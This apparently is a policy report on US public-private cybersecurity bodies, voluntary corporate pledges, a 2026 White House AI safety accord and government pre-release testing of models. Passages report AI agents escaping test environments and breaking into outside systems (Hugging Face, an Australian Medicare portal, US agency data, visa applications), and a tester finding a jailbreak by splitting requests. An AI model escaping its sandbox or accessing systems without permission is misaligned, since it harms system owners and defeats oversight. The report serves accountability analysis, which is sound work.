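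Federal funding can make up for that, but it can also end. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, lost its CISA funding at the end of September 2025 and switched to paid membership.

Other ISACs complain of weaker federal support. Scott Algeier, who runs the information technology industry's ISAC (IT-ISAC), told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that important working groups had stopped after DHS abolished CIPAC, the council that let companies advise the government in private. IT-ISAC's *The Building Blocks of a Better CISA Partnership* summarises his testimony. IT-ISAC was tracking more than 330 groups of attackers and had counted nearly 80 percent more ransomware incidents in 2025 than in 2024. Algeier asked CISA to assign its own analysts to particular sectors and to convene the people who could redesign disclosure and patching to keep up with attacks sped up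 by AI.

CISA also runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system that exchanges threat information without waiting for an analyst. The 2015 Information Sharing Act required DHS to build it, and it began in 2016. If one participant sees an attack coming from a particular internet address, its computer can send the address to CISA's system, which passes it to the other participants' computers.

The best public record of its use is *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), from the DHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. The report's counts come from CISA's data and cover both threat indicators and defensive measures.

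| Year | Items shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,732,389 | 188 |
| 2018 | 4,407,831 | 252 |
| 2019 | 4,584,463 | 268 |
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 150 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 105 |

A few large contributors account for most of the swings. The total collapsed after a federal participant that had shared about 9 million items stopped in 2022, and it recovered after a cybersecurity company joined in March 2024. That company supplied 89 percent of the items in the collection open to everyone and 83 percent of those in the federal collection. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The total also counts an item twice if it appears in two collections.

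The fall in participants from 304 to 105 is more informative, because organisations left even though joining was free. In an earlier review, the inspector general criticised CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors, The Record reported in 2024. The quality of the information seems to have mattered too. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found limited progress on it, and CISA officials later said that users could cope with the volume but struggled to pick out what was relevant to their sector. For example, a water utility whose equipment can block only a few thousand internet addresses gains little from a list of a million.

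For the 2025 review, the inspector general's staff approached 135 participants in the exchange. Only 10 responded, none of them federal, and all those interviewed called the exchange useful. People who no longer used the system had little reason to reply. Running the exchange costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

The government's classified information has proved less valuable than expected, though it is supposedly one of the main reasons to partner with the government. CISA shared 2,315 classified items with a few infrastructure companies in 2023. It shared none in 2024 because it had decided that the results did not justify the expense.

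None of these counts shows whether anyone stopped an attack. In 2023 GAO recommended that ONCD choose ways to measure the results of the government's threat-sharing programmes. ONCD agreed with the finding but rejected the recommendation. Measuring attacks that never happened is difficult, but a sample of participants could at least report how many attacks they had blocked using shared items.

CISA told the inspector general that it had no immediate plan to close the exchange, even if the Act expired, and promised to evaluate the exchange's costs and benefits by June 2026.

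### The NIST framework

In 2012 Congress failed to pass a law setting security standards for critical infrastructure. In February 2013 President Obama gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to produce a cybersecurity framework that companies could choose whether to use. NIST is a Commerce Department agency with no power to regulate companies. It asked for public comments and held five workshops between April and November, in Washington, Pittsburgh, San Diego, Dallas and Raleigh, where companies, security experts and officials worked through drafts. NIST published the first version on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order.

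The 2018 version of the framework organises security work under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It divides these into 23 categories and 108 more specific outcomes, and cites existing standards for achieving each one. A company describes which outcomes it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then plans how to close the gap. NIST added a sixth function, govern, in 2024.

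People had downloaded the framework about 1.6 million times by October 2021, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022). Downloads do not prove use, so GAO asked the agencies responsible for the 16 critical infrastructure sectors what they knew about adoption. Agencies for three sectors had determined adoption among at least some organisations, those for four had taken first steps to do so, and those for nine had taken none. The agencies' methods varied widely.

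| Sector | Method | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense industry | Check of contract terms | About 95 percent of contracts, excluding off-the-shelf goods, required related controls | A contract term does not prove compliance |
| Government | Agencies' own risk reports | 71 of 96 federal agencies were at risk or high risk, partly for lack of adoption | A 2017 order had made use compulsory for them |
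| Water | Voluntary technical assessments | 146 of 264 eligible utilities had adopted it | The country has about 50,000 community water systems |
| Energy | Poll sent to 145 experts at 77 companies | 71 percent of respondents used it, alone or with a similar energy tool | The Energy Department itself wanted broader data |
| Information technology and seven other sectors | Survey of smaller businesses | 63 of 100 respondents used it | No sector had more than 40 respondents |
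| Food and agriculture | Questions to about 350 representatives | Too few replies to be useful | |

The 100 smaller businesses were volunteers, and businesses that already use the framework may be more willing to answer questions about it. Even a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about nine points either way.

Evidence of better security is even scarcer. The Environmental Protection Agency found that use of the recommended controls rose by about 32 percent among the 146 water utilities, but those utilities had asked for help, and the agency did not compare them with similar ones that hadn't. The agencies responsible for 11 sectors could not identify any improvements.

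GAO had been asking for better measurement for years. In 2020 it found that only two of nine lead agencies had a way to determine adoption of the framework. Treasury officials said they could not make banks answer questions, and suggested more banks would use the framework if regulators recognised it. The framework could spread partly because it was voluntary, but this also left most of the agencies with no way to find out who was using it.

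### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in August 2021 so that companies and agencies could plan defenses before a major attack. A statute passed that January had authorised a joint planning office at the agency. PubKGroup's *CISA Launches New Public-Private Defense Collaborative* lists nine initial industry partners, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Verizon, and describes ransomware as an early priority.

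Companies are free to refuse to take part. According to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*, participation does not affect a company's chances of winning federal contracts, and questions of national policy belong in other bodies.

JCDC faced an early test in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that thousands of products use to record events. JCDC members used a shared chat channel to compare what they were seeing, while CISA kept a public list of affected products. Seven months later, the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, but it warned that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade. JCDC plausibly helped, although companies had strong reasons to respond quickly without it.

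The other evidence comes mainly from CISA, whose *JCDC Success Stories* mentions joint alerts, faster updates to a catalog of flaws that attackers are using, and comments from hundreds of participants on a guide to safer software design. *Shaping the legacy of partnership between government and private sector globally* praises the trust that grew between members, but Romans, who wrote it, helped run JCDC. JCDC also held two exercises on AI security incidents in 2024 and published a guide to sharing information about them in January 2025. These activities are sensible, but Congress cannot determine from a list of them how many attacks they stopped.

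GAO heard less favorable accounts from critical infrastructure companies and other groups that work with CISA. Defense Daily's *Critical Infrastructure Stakeholders Cite Challenges In Working With CISA, GAO Reports* describes complaints about slow replies, inconsistent information sharing and confusion over whom to contact.

The collaborative then lost most of its contract staff because DHS did not renew a contract in time. The contract expired on 25 July 2025, and one person told Cybersecurity Dive that the number of contractors from the technology firm ICF fell from more than 100 to 10. CISA itself had lost around 1,000 staff by September 2026, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House also left CISA out of its public plans for the new task force.

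### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major incidents and published its findings. DHS set it up in February 2022 under an order from President Biden, with members from government and private companies. According to Barnabi in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*, it was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The cyber board was much weaker because it could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents.

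Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined an intrusion into Microsoft's email service the previous year. Hackers linked to China had obtained a digital signing key, created by Microsoft in 2016, and used it to forge logins. They read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The State Department noticed the intrusion first, partly because it had paid for more detailed logs than Microsoft's standard service included.

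The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticised the company's security culture, according to Lawfare. It also found that Microsoft had gone months without correcting an inaccurate public explanation of the theft. Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

Microsoft responded quickly, telling employees in May 2024 to put security ahead of new features and tying part of senior executives' pay to security goals. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. Microsoft had begun a security programme in November 2023, before the report came out, so the changes cannot all be credited to the board. In July 2025, hackers linked to China also exploited another Microsoft product, SharePoint, after an incomplete patch. Still, few voluntary bodies can point to such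 specific changes at such a large company.

Trump's administration dismissed the members of the board and of every other DHS advisory committee on 20 January 2025, its first day in office. An official memo said the aim was to eliminate "the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The dismissals left the board's investigation of the Salt Typhoon attacks unfinished. In those attacks, Chinese-linked hackers had entered the networks of at least nine telecommunications companies. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reports that the dismissals also covered the AI Safety and Security Board.

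The administration left Biden's order on the cyber board in force, so DHS could appoint new members without starting again. Senator Mark Warner and colleagues asked it to re-establish the board.

### Why some bodies worked better than others

A narrow task seems useful mainly when members already want someone to do it. It helped the Year 2000 council, which could ask every industry how many of its systems it had repaired. The automated exchange also had a narrow task, moving threat information between computers, but it lost about two thirds of its participants in four years. NSTAC's remit covered almost anything to do with national communications, and it still produced the coordinating center.

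The Year 2000 council also had a deadline that nobody could move. NIST's one-year deadline was less absolute but got the framework written on time, though companies had no deadline for adopting it. ISACs have operated for more than 25 years without any deadline, because attacks keep coming. AI-found flaws are more like those attacks than like the Year 2000 problem, so a deadline for each flaw, such as the one in Anthropic's disclosure policy, makes more sense than one date for the whole effort.

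Members stay in an ISAC when they get something useful back, and an ISAC that charges fees finds out quickly whether they do. The Cyber Safety Review Board is an exception. It had no legal power over Microsoft, but the company cooperated with an inquiry that brought it mostly embarrassment, perhaps because it relied on the government as an email customer and could hardly refuse.

Trusted staff matter most when members share sensitive information in a hurry. A company will describe an attack in a chat channel if it knows who is reading, and new contractors cannot quickly replace those relationships. The NIST framework depended much less on such relationships once it was finished. Most people who downloaded it had probably never met anyone from NIST, and staff cuts at CISA did not make the document less usable. A partnership that expects to lose staff would benefit from writing down what it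 has learned before they leave.

None of this protects a body from officials who no longer want it. NSTAC survived with a modest recent record, while the review board lost its members less than a year after its strongest report. In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a law to create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A statute would be harder to undo than an executive order, but the board would still need people willing to appoint its members and let them finish an inquiry.

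## Public pledges and whether they were kept

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to government that carries no legal penalty of its own. Officials can secure one in weeks, without Congress, and the company gets credit on the day it makes the promise. Four tests help to tell whether the promise is likely to change anything:

- **Specific:** can an outsider tell what the company has to do?
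- **New:** would the company have done it anyway?
- **Checkable:** can someone outside the company find out whether it did?
- **Costly to break:** does the company lose customers, contracts or a lawsuit if it fails?

Suppose a software company promises to spend $1 billion on security over five years. If it was already spending $200 million a year, the promise requires no new spending. And if its accounts don't list security spending separately, outsiders can't check whether it kept the promise, so it loses little by falling short.

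### The August 2021 summit

On 25 August 2021, President Biden met the heads of technology, energy, finance, insurance and education organisations at the White House. Three months earlier, a ransomware attack had led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast. Biden told the visitors that the government could not protect critical infrastructure alone. The White House published a list of their pledges the same day.

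| Company | Pledge | What an outsider can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $20 billion on security over five years | No separate figure in its accounts |
| Microsoft | $150 million in technical services for governments | Upgrades at federal agencies |
| Google | $10 billion on security over five years | Individual grants, but no total |
| Google | Help 100,000 Americans earn digital skills certificates | Google's own course records |
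| IBM | Train 150,000 people in three years and work with more than 20 historically Black colleges | 20 partner colleges by September 2022 |
| Amazon | Free security training for the public and free login keys for cloud customers | Both available within months |
| Apple | Push suppliers to improve their security | No target or date to check against |

The largest pledges are the hardest to check. Microsoft had been spending about $1 billion a year on security since 2015, so its pledge of $4 billion a year looked like a real increase, but much of that money would go into products the company sells. Google's pledge covered its own security programmes as well as help for open-source software. The pledge leaves unclear whether, for example, the $5.4 billion Google paid for the security company Mandiant in 2022 should count. Both five-year periods ended in August 2026, and neither company's accounts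 show whether it reached its target.

Amazon's pledge was smaller and much easier to verify. By October 2021 anyone could take the training. Amazon limited the free keys, small devices that confirm a person's identity at login, to US account holders who had spent more than $100 a month, a narrower group than the White House had suggested in its announcement.

Microsoft kept its $150 million pledge but still left the government with a problem. ProPublica's *Microsoft's "Free" Plan to Upgrade Government Cybersecurity* (2024) reported that the company gave agencies upgraded security products for a limited time, along with consultants to install them. Former Microsoft salespeople said the company expected agencies to start paying afterwards because switching to a competitor would be expensive and disruptive. Microsoft said its only goal was to answer an urgent request from the administration.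 The agencies probably became more secure, but the pledge also worked as a sales campaign, and competitors had no chance to bid for the work.

### The open-source meeting after Log4j

The White House held a narrower meeting on 13 January 2022, a month after researchers disclosed the flaw in Log4j, a program maintained by volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation and used by some of the world's richest companies. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, brought federal agencies together with Apache, the Linux Foundation and companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and IBM. They discussed how to prevent, find and fix flaws in open-source code, and how to get fixes to users faster.

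The meeting produced no budget. In May the Linux Foundation and its Open Source Security Foundation held a second summit in Washington and published a ten-part plan that included security training, code audits, better scanning tools and a team of experts to help maintainers in an emergency. They estimated that the plan would cost $68.4 million in the first year and $79.5 million in the second. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware together pledged a little over $30 million, about a fifth of the two-year total.

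The plan does better on the first test than most of the 2021 pledges because each part had a price. Code audits would cost $53 million over two years and were meant to cover up to 200 of the most important components. At the second-year budget of $42 million, that comes to $210,000 per component. The plan does less well on newness because some of the money was for work already under way, such as Sigstore, a free service for signing software so that users can confirm where it came from.

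Later events suggest that the help missed some important projects. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, happened to notice a back door in xz Utils, a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of its overworked maintainer, who had described it in 2022 as an unpaid hobby project. A German public agency paid for the 2024 audit of PHP.

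The meeting still had some value, because it gave companies and maintainers a shared list of problems with the cost of fixing each, and some of the money followed. But the companies had promised only a fifth of what the plan needed, and nobody at the meeting could make them pay the rest.

### The 2023 AI commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 12 September eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

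The July round of commitments applied to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released. The September round applied to models more powerful than the signing company's most powerful existing model. Under the July terms, a company a year behind the leaders could have signed without the commitments applying to its next model. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

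In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of these promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They disagreed on 117, which the whole team discussed and settled. The team counted only information available by the end of 2024.

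The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Test models by deliberately attacking them (red-teaming) | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk named |
| Share information about risks | All 16 had joined a forum for it, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed non-public sharing with the government |
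| Protect model weights | 11 companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average 34 percent; eight companies scored zero |
| Label AI-made images and audio | Average 92 percent |
| Report publicly on models | All reported capabilities; all but Apple reported inappropriate uses |
| Study risks to society | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
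| Help address society's greatest challenges | None showed support for efforts to help citizens understand AI |

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The study's abstract gives an average score of 17 percent for this area, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. Only the lower figure fits the rest of the paper. Each company could earn up to three points for weight security, but 11 earned none and no company earned all three. The average therefore could not have exceeded 21 percent.

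The best score, for labelling, is also misleading. Companies that make no image or audio models received full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent, still the highest for any commitment.

The method can understate what companies did. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, and a lab has good reason not to reveal how it guards its weights. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security would score the same as one with none. Still, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points for weight security, so companies can disclose something about it without helping thieves.

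The method can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that worked against them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection.

The study also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent. Since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. OpenAI, for instance, had hired more than 50 outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised to do such testing. But the pledge may have sped up the creation of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body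 for sharing safety information that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded five days after the July announcement.

The public reporting commitment was the easiest for outsiders to check, because they could see when a report was missing but had no comparable way to spot a missing defense against insider theft. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. Journalists asked whether Google had broken its promise to the White House. Google called the release experimental and published a short report about three weeks later.

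### Enforcing a pledge as a deceptive practice

A broken pledge may still violate consumer protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

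The closest precedent is Safe Harbor, which let US companies bring personal data from Europe if they publicly certified that they followed certain privacy rules. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to be certified or to comply. In January 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that breaking privacy promises to their customers could lead to similar action, wherever they had made them.

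The White House pledges are harder to enforce, for three main reasons. Many are so vague that a court would struggle to decide whether a company had broken them, as with "advancing AI safety research". Customers may also never have relied on them, since few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's pledges to the White House. And breaking a promise does not prove that it was deceptive when the company made it. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company never intended to keep the promise, or kept claiming to follow it after it had stopped.

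If a lab states on its website that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, but it has never hired one, the statement is false, and a business customer might well have relied on it. A vaguer statement, such as that the lab "takes safety seriously", contains almost nothing that could be disproved.

State law may reach further, and most of the leading AI labs have their headquarters in California. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court held that the state's false advertising law could apply to Nike's public statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike later settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false. Investors can also sue over false statements, but in 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code. The court found that the code expressed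 aspirations and did not guarantee anyone's conduct.

Penalties for a first offense under section 5 are usually light. The FTC typically obtains an order to stop, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision limited its power to recover money for customers. Breaking the order is much more expensive. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 for violating a 2011 order by using phone numbers it had collected for security to target advertisements. A company that has never been under such an order faces less risk from a vague pledge.

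### The incidents of summer 2026

Most of the 2023 commitments concerned how people might use a model or what it might produce for them. By the summer of 2026 the labs had a different problem, because their models had begun breaking into other organisations' systems during tests.

In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a testing area and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. Nextgov/FCW reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census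 Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

An OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, as Fortune reported that month.

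The companies made these disclosures themselves, so the count depends partly on how hard each one looked and how much it was willing to admit. The disclosures still raised the political pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 22 September, three quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Basu notes that on the day of the White House signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

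### How the White House accord came about

President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The document has one page of text and one of signatures.

Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the first draft. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the idea to a conversation at a state dinner the week before, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House. Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang, who helped win support, and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch. Two of the people who spoke to Politico said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

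If this account is right, the White House provided the occasion and some of the wording, while a company that would be bound by the promises led the drafting. That probably helped get six rivals to sign within about a week, but it also made the text less likely to include anything a signatory found burdensome.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, although both had signed in 2023. Their decision not to sign is the best evidence that an invited company could refuse, but it also means the accord leaves out two of the largest providers of computing for AI models.

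Basu reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A moral obligation can influence a chief executive who cares about it or fears embarrassment, but the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it.

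### The four layers

Each company promised four layers of control. The exact wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
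2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If an agent escapes a test environment and enters a hospital's network, the first layer should detect the connection and cut it off. If it doesn't, the internal team should find out why and have the alarm repaired. The outside auditor might later run a similar test to check the repair. The board committee would read both reports and could demand more money or a delay if the problem continued.

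Banks divide work in a similar way, for the sound reason that the people who build a control are poorly placed to judge it. But none of the four layers includes warning the owner of a breached system, so in this example nobody has told the hospital. Failure to warn the owner was also the main failure in the Australian case. The administration's new AI task force dealt with part of this gap in October. Its first action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told labs to report such incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

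Some companies already had some of these layers. OpenAI, for example, set up an independent board safety committee in 2024. Audits and internal controls were also in draft state and federal rules, and The News International reports that California passed the first law on audit standards in September. In part of the accord, then, these companies promised to do what they already did or might soon be required to do.

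### The 2023 and 2026 texts compared

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, 16 in the end | Six |
| Scope | Eight subjects, from red-teaming to public education | Four layers of control over a company's own models |
| Outside scrutiny | Outsiders test the model | Outsiders assess the company's controls |
| Who receives the findings | The public, for reports on capabilities, limits and safety tests | A committee of the board |
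| Theft of model weights | A separate commitment | Not named in the four layers |
| Labelling AI-made content | Included for images and audio | Not included |
| If a law follows | Commitments last until regulation covers the same issues | Companies say they will act whether or not a law requires it |

The accord suits the problem of 2026 better than the 2023 pledges do, because in it the companies promised to stop models from entering systems they shouldn't, whereas in 2023 they promised to test whether models could control other systems. An audit of controls can also reveal more than a test of one model, since it can show whether the company would notice if the next model misbehaved. However, the accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows a company to hire someone to run a few tests and count that as the third layer.

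The accord is weaker on openness than the 2023 text, which promised public reports. That promise let outsiders notice that Google's report was missing. Under the accord, bad news goes to directors, who have a duty to the company and may prefer to keep it quiet. In 2025, Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and allow the public to verify them, for example through a report from each company after six months.

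Like the 2023 commitments, the new text has different kinds of businesses make the same promises. Nvidia develops models but earns most of its money from chips, and it would learn little about how customers use those chips by monitoring its own models.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The meetings could make the promises more credible, because a company that falls behind will have to explain itself to its rivals.

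### Dates for the promises

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. On 3 December 2026 the task force met all six signatories and they agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of these deadlines had arrived by early December, so it is too soon to judge whether the companies met them. The last column below lists what an outsider could ask to see.

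| Deadline | Promise | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who leads it and who can overrule them |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and contract terms |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | The plan itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The text of the standards |
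| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | The members' names and the date |

This is an improvement on 2023, when the White House created no way to follow up. Companies that must report back to the same officials have more reason to act than companies that only had to sign a pledge. At the meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

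Only the plan for technical controls has to be announced, so a company could meet the other four deadlines in private. The promise about the board is also weaker than the rest, because the companies said only that they "will aim" to hold the meeting. The controls must monitor "critical areas" that still lack a full definition, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 pointed out in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

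The dates should make deception easier to prove, because a lab's statement to customers in February that an outside auditor is checking its controls, for example, will be either true or false. The FTC could act on a false statement, but its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). He will know exactly what the companies promised, but he may hesitate to bring a case that would reflect badly on an accord the president signed.

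Much will depend on the auditors, whom each lab will choose and pay, as companies do with financial auditors. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, and Andersen missed or tolerated one of the largest accounting frauds in US history. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board that inspects the auditors of public companies. The accord provides for no such inspection. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed the idea of independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to the leaders of the companies they audit.

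The schedule also has no deadline for auditors to finish. A lab could hire an auditor on 31 December, never receive a completed audit, and still meet every deadline in the schedule.

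## Voluntary government testing of models before release

Unlike the auditors in the White House accord, government testers don't depend on a lab for their fees. They may also know things that no private auditor knows, such as which control systems foreign hackers are trying to enter, and how. If a lab gives officials early access to a model, they can check whether it would help with such an attack and warn the lab without revealing the intelligence behind the test. In return, the government learns what the model can do before criminals or foreign spies can use it. It also gets a say in who else receives the model early, such as banks and power companies that want to find the flaws in their own systems first.

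### The testing agreements

CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company agreed to provide major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Late that year the two institutes published the results of joint tests on one model from each company.

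On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI), according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Labs often give CAISI copies of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and a user might later find a way around the refusal. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. NIST says the agreements have led to product improvements but names none, and the number of evaluations doesn't measure their effect.

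Neither announcement includes a commitment to publish the results. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the president's new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### What section 3 of the order provides

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, gave the leading role in testing to other agencies. Section 3 told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a testing process within 60 days. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

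The process depends on a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. The agencies set a threshold, and a model that exceeds it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab might learn that its model exceeded the threshold without learning which tests it passed. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered model.

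The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a lab can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

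The 30 days end when the partners get the model, although many news reports describe the period as a wait before public release.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or any other required approval for releasing a model. This only prevents agencies from citing section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme. Section 5 of the order preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic the same month.

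### One model, step by step

Suppose a lab wants to give a new model to trusted partners on 3 March 2027 and to the public on 31 March. These dates are invented; the order sets only the 30-day limit.

| Date | What happens | What the lab could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The lab asks whether the model is covered | Not ask |
| 25 January | The NSA director designates it a covered frontier model | Leave the process |
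| 1 February | The lab gives the government access | Offer ten days, or none |
| 16 February | The lab and officials agree on partners, including a rural hospital group and a power company | Choose its own customers |
| 22 February | Testers report that users can get an attack on substation software by splitting the request into harmless-looking steps | Repair the safeguard, delay the release or do nothing |
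| 3 March | The partners start scanning their own systems | Wait |
| 31 March | The lab releases the model to everyone | Wait |

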